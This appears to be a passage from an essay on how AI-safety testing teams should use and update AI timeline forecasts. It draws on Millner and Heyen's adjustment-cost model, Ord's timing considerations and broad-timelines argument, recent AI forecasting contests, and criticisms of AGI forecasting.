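In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that people should have made much of this update months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. This seems partly right. Forecasters who expected METR to confirm the companies' accounts should have moved their dates before it did. But company staff may exaggerate, and Kokotajlo had put only about a 4% chance on trends accelerating as much as they did, so a large update afterward is reasonable. A forecaster who makes 25 independent predictions at 4% should expect one of them to come true.

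Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now overreacted, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility. The evidence is hard to check, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. A team could decide in advance which measurements would trigger a new forecast, such as a doubling time leaving its expected range. It would then be less likely to wait for a prominent report, or to rewrite its forecast after every striking demonstration.

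Some revisions don't reflect new evidence. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one reader gave timelines, then changed them after thinking more carefully and admitted that the views weren't very stable. Forecasters can also change what they are forecasting. In August the group decided to forecast what would happen if developers moved as fast as was technically feasible, after discovering that its members had assumed different things about slowdowns. Teams should record whether each revision comes from new data, a new method or second thoughts, because only the first shows how quickly the world is changing.

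Frequent updates may not make a forecast more precise. When a reader asked whether data from 2026 should reduce uncertainty about automated coding, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average but might not. If progress disappoints, the probability spreads over more distant years, when growth in computing power and staff should be slower. Waiting a year could therefore widen a team's forecast range.

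### When short forecasts can replace long ones

A team that can change its plans every quarter may not need to know what AI will be like in 2030. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, examined when this is true. In their model, someone repeatedly chooses a level of activity *X*, such as how much to spend on defences. The best level in each period is *θ*, which the decision maker can't know in advance. Each period has two losses:

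- ½(*X* − *θ*)² for choosing the wrong level, and
- ½*α*(change in *X*)² for changing it.

The second loss penalises sudden changes. Raising *X* by four in one step adds 8*α* to the loss, whereas four steps of one add 2*α* in total. This should favour long forecasts, since they let the decision maker start early and move gradually. Each period, the decision maker receives new forecasts of every future period.

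The best new level is a weighted average of the current level and the expected values of *θ* in this period and later ones. The weight on the value *t* periods ahead is

(*a*/*α*) × (*aβ*)^*t*

where *β* is the value of a gain next period relative to the same gain now, and *a* is the weight on the current level, which rises with *α*. Take *β* = 0.95 and *α* = 3, which Millner and Heyen consider a fairly large adjustment cost. The decision maker then puts 58% of the weight on staying put, 19% on present conditions, 21% on the next four periods and only 2% on everything later.

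Millner and Heyen then asked how the decision maker would divide a fixed total of forecasting precision between near and distant periods. The decision maker put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when changes were very expensive.

A long forecast doesn't have to be very good if the decision maker expects new forecasts later, because next year's short forecast can correct an error in today's long one. Considered on its own, a long forecast often looks more valuable than a short one, because people know less about the distant future and an early warning improves every decision until the event.

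A period in the model is the time between forecast updates. For a team that updates quarterly, one to four periods is three months to a year, and ten is two and a half years. These lengths are only a rough guide for AI, because they assume a *β* of 0.95 per period. At quarterly updates, that means valuing gains a year away about 19% less than gains today, and many people who work on catastrophic risks would discount the future much less.

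More importantly, the decision maker in the model can always reverse a change by paying for it. Millner and Heyen note that when someone makes a single decision and waits a fixed time for the result, as in planting crops, the forecast needs to look that far ahead. They also think the model suits adapting to climate change locally better than preventing it globally, because global action changes the climate that people are trying to predict. Similarly, the model probably suits a testing team better than a government whose rules could slow the AI progress it is trying to forecast.

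AI safeguards are often slow to build, but a company may be able to build them in stages. Suppose they cost 10 units and take a year, a disaster would cost 100, and a model released in a year has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A short forecast in six months will reveal whether the model will be dangerous. If the company waits for that forecast, it can't finish the safeguards in time, and its expected loss is 20. If it commits to the whole project now, it pays 10.

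Now suppose the first six months of work cost only 3, and the company can stop there. The expected cost of the work is then 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.4. Starting makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above about 3%, compared with 10% if the company had to commit to all the work at once. So a very rough long forecast is enough to decide whether to start, but the company needs a good short one before deciding whether to finish.

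This doesn't work for decisions that a company can't take in stages or undo, such as training a model whose weights someone could steal.

For some questions, a developer can also replace a long-range forecast with an expensive measurement. 80,000 Hours estimates that spending 100,000 times more on computing while a model works on a problem can give it abilities that would otherwise be two years away. A test that normally costs $1 would then cost $100,000, so a developer could afford this only for a few important tasks. The test would also miss abilities that depend on new training methods.

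### What to start early and what to leave

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, discussed five considerations for deciding when to do such work:

- **Nearsightedness.** Distant threats are hard to make out, so people who work on them too early may choose the wrong problem or the wrong solution.
- **Course setting.** If a group is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more by finding out sooner.
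- **Self-improvement.** People who learn a skill early have longer to use it.
- **Growth.** Early effort can attract money and people, who then attract more.
- **Serial depth.** Some projects have stages that people must complete in order, so extra staff can't make up for a late start.

Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, and the other four are reasons to start now. The next table applies them to forecasting and to building tests.

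| Consideration | Forecasting | Building tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | leave details of distant models until developers settle on a design | don't write tasks for systems that may never exist |
| Course setting | find out early which decisions depend on a forecast | check that a type of test is useful before staff write hundreds of tasks |
| Self-improvement | score many short forecasts and learn from the errors | build software and methods that will work for later tests |
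| Growth | train people who can go on to train others | recruit test designers before the need is urgent |
| Serial depth | start recording data that can't be recovered later | start early on tasks that need trials, human timings and corrections |

Ord thought that nearsightedness could easily make specific research in 2014 worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. He was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

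These judgements assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which was a reasonable reading of expert surveys at the time. An organisation that grows by 20% a year becomes 237 times as large in 30 years but only 1.4 times as large in two. If the important decisions are two years away, growth is a much weaker reason to postpone direct work. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait, because testers can already study models that may closely resemble the dangerous ones.

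Serial depth may now be the most important of the five for test builders, because writing, timing and correcting tasks takes months, and more money can't always make up for a late start.

### A portfolio for early and late arrival

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) argues against planning for a single date. Experts still disagree widely, and many are very uncertain themselves. Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. The essay roughly defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

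Even people with a reputation for short timelines spread their probabilities widely. Kokotajlo thought at the time that 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he put the chance of its arriving by then at only 27%. His median was 2030, and he put the chance of its arriving after 2050 at 10%. Someone who heard only the median would probably imagine a range of a few years.

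Ord recommends that governments and other institutions prepare more for transformative AI arriving early, because that is when people will be least ready. Specialists in AI risk may instead have too few projects that take five years or more to produce results. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a project that needs five years to succeed keeps about 80% of its expected value. It is still the better choice if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as valuable as a project with immediate results.

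The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts change that calculation for anyone who accepts them. According to Mowshowitz, its forecasters now see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At 65%, a five-year project keeps at most 35% of its value, so it has to be about three times as valuable as the quick one to match it. Ord also mentions that fewer people do this work now than probably will later, which is another reason to favour acting immediately.

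Even a 65% forecast leaves a 35% chance that AI arrives later, and a team that plans only for 2027 would be badly prepared for that. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must not need more time than 2027 allows and must include a fallback in case AI takes longer.

A testing team's portfolio could include harder tasks for next year's models, training for new test designers, and a collection of older models for checking new tests. The tasks help most if progress is fast. The training and the collection should remain useful even if AI systems change a lot in the nine years to 2035. As Forethought notes, there were no large language models nine years before the essay appeared, and a tester then could hardly have written today's tasks.

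Ord also suggests that people who take long timelines seriously should spend less time following daily AI news. This is another reason for forecasters to decide in advance what will trigger an update and otherwise leave the forecast unchanged.

### Waiting for AI forecasters

Human forecasters may soon cost far more than AI systems that predict equally well. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points a year earlier.

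Cheap AI forecasters would make frequent updates more practical. In the random-walk model, the square-root rule for test intervals also applies to forecast updates if the loss is proportional to the squared error. If updates became 100 times cheaper, a team that now updates every quarter should update about every nine days.

But these contests provide little evidence of how well bots can forecast AI in 2031. Their questions are settled within months, while nobody can score a five-year forecast until five years have passed, and by then the model that made it will be obsolete. Researchers can't simply test today's models by asking them to forecast 2026 as if it were 2021, because the models may have learned what happened from their training data.

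Long-range forecasts are also less independent. A forecasting contest has many questions about different subjects, so luck tends to average out, but twenty forecasts about AI in 2031 may all depend on whether AI can speed up its own development. A bot that misjudges this could get nearly all of them wrong, even if it has an excellent record on elections and economic data.

Whether to wait for AI forecasters depends mainly on which decisions will come up in the meantime. In the earlier safeguard example, knowing the trend was worth 4 units to a company that had no test. Suppose a human team can provide this forecast now for 2 units, and in a year an AI system will be able to provide one for 0.1 units. The company will probably want a new forecast next year anyway, because today's will be out of date. The human forecast therefore has to pay for itself within the year, which it does if there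 is more than a 50% chance that the company will have to make a release decision during that year.

Some work is worth doing now even if AI forecasters become excellent. They will need clear questions, records of past forecasts and measurements of today's models, and people can't always collect these later. For instance, a company may withdraw an old model before anyone has run it on a new test. Other work can wait, such as a long report on AI in the 2030s that nobody plans to use before 2028.

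Waiting is riskiest if progress is fast. AI forecasters would then improve quickly, but so would the models they make forecasts about. A company might face its most important decision before it had good reason to trust an AI's long-range advice.

### The case against more forecasting

Some critics think people put too much effort into predicting when AGI will arrive and too little into working out what it will be like. Before the industrial revolution, they argue, it would have been more useful to know which industries would change first than the year. Similarly, a testing team that knows whether models will become dangerous in hacking before biology can choose which tests to build. The team can't make that choice from an arrival date for AGI, though it still needs some idea of the timing to decide how quickly to build the tests.

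AGI may also be too vague to forecast. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told HotNews.ro that the term made sense when AI systems only played games like chess and Go, but means less now that they are fairly general. Forethought argues that a vague concept can still be useful, comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, but it was still sensible to bring ropes and a camera. Similarly, the concept of AGI is useful for planning from a distance and becomes less useful as AGI gets close.

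If forecasters also predict specific events along the way, people can start to judge a long forecast before its final date. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise and had come with predictions for earlier dates. Redwood therefore tried to define the prediction more exactly and to describe what would have to happen before 2027 for it to be likely.

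A third criticism is that forecasts don't influence decision-makers. Forecasts have received at least some attention from them. HotNews.ro notes that US Vice-President JD Vance referred to *AI 2027* in an interview in May 2025, and the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. It is much harder to show that either changed a decision.

Attention to a forecast can do harm if people misunderstand it. Forethought warns that ministers who hear that experts are uncertain may choose the timeline they prefer. Many people understood *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and if 2027 passes without the events it describes, they may dismiss everyone who took the scenario seriously. Forecasters can make these misunderstandings less likely by publishing a range and saying beforehand which results would change their minds.

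More forecasts also add little if they all rely on the same evidence. This autumn's shorter timelines are based largely on METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who helped start the recent round of warnings, as saying that the debate most urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. A funder who agrees should probably pay for another measurement before funding further interpretation of METR's assessment.

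Forecasters should also ask whether their disagreements matter for the decision. In Cook's model of spending on AI safety, small shifts in confidence about timelines brought almost no gain. Suppose a company would strengthen its security if it saw more than a 10% chance of AI automating all white-collar work before 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance at 35 to 65%, and a sceptic who thinks those estimates are three times too high would still put it at 12 to 22%. More work on the forecast wouldn't change the company's decision. But if the company would pause training only above 30%, the disagreement matters, and it would be worth paying someone to look for evidence that could resolve it.
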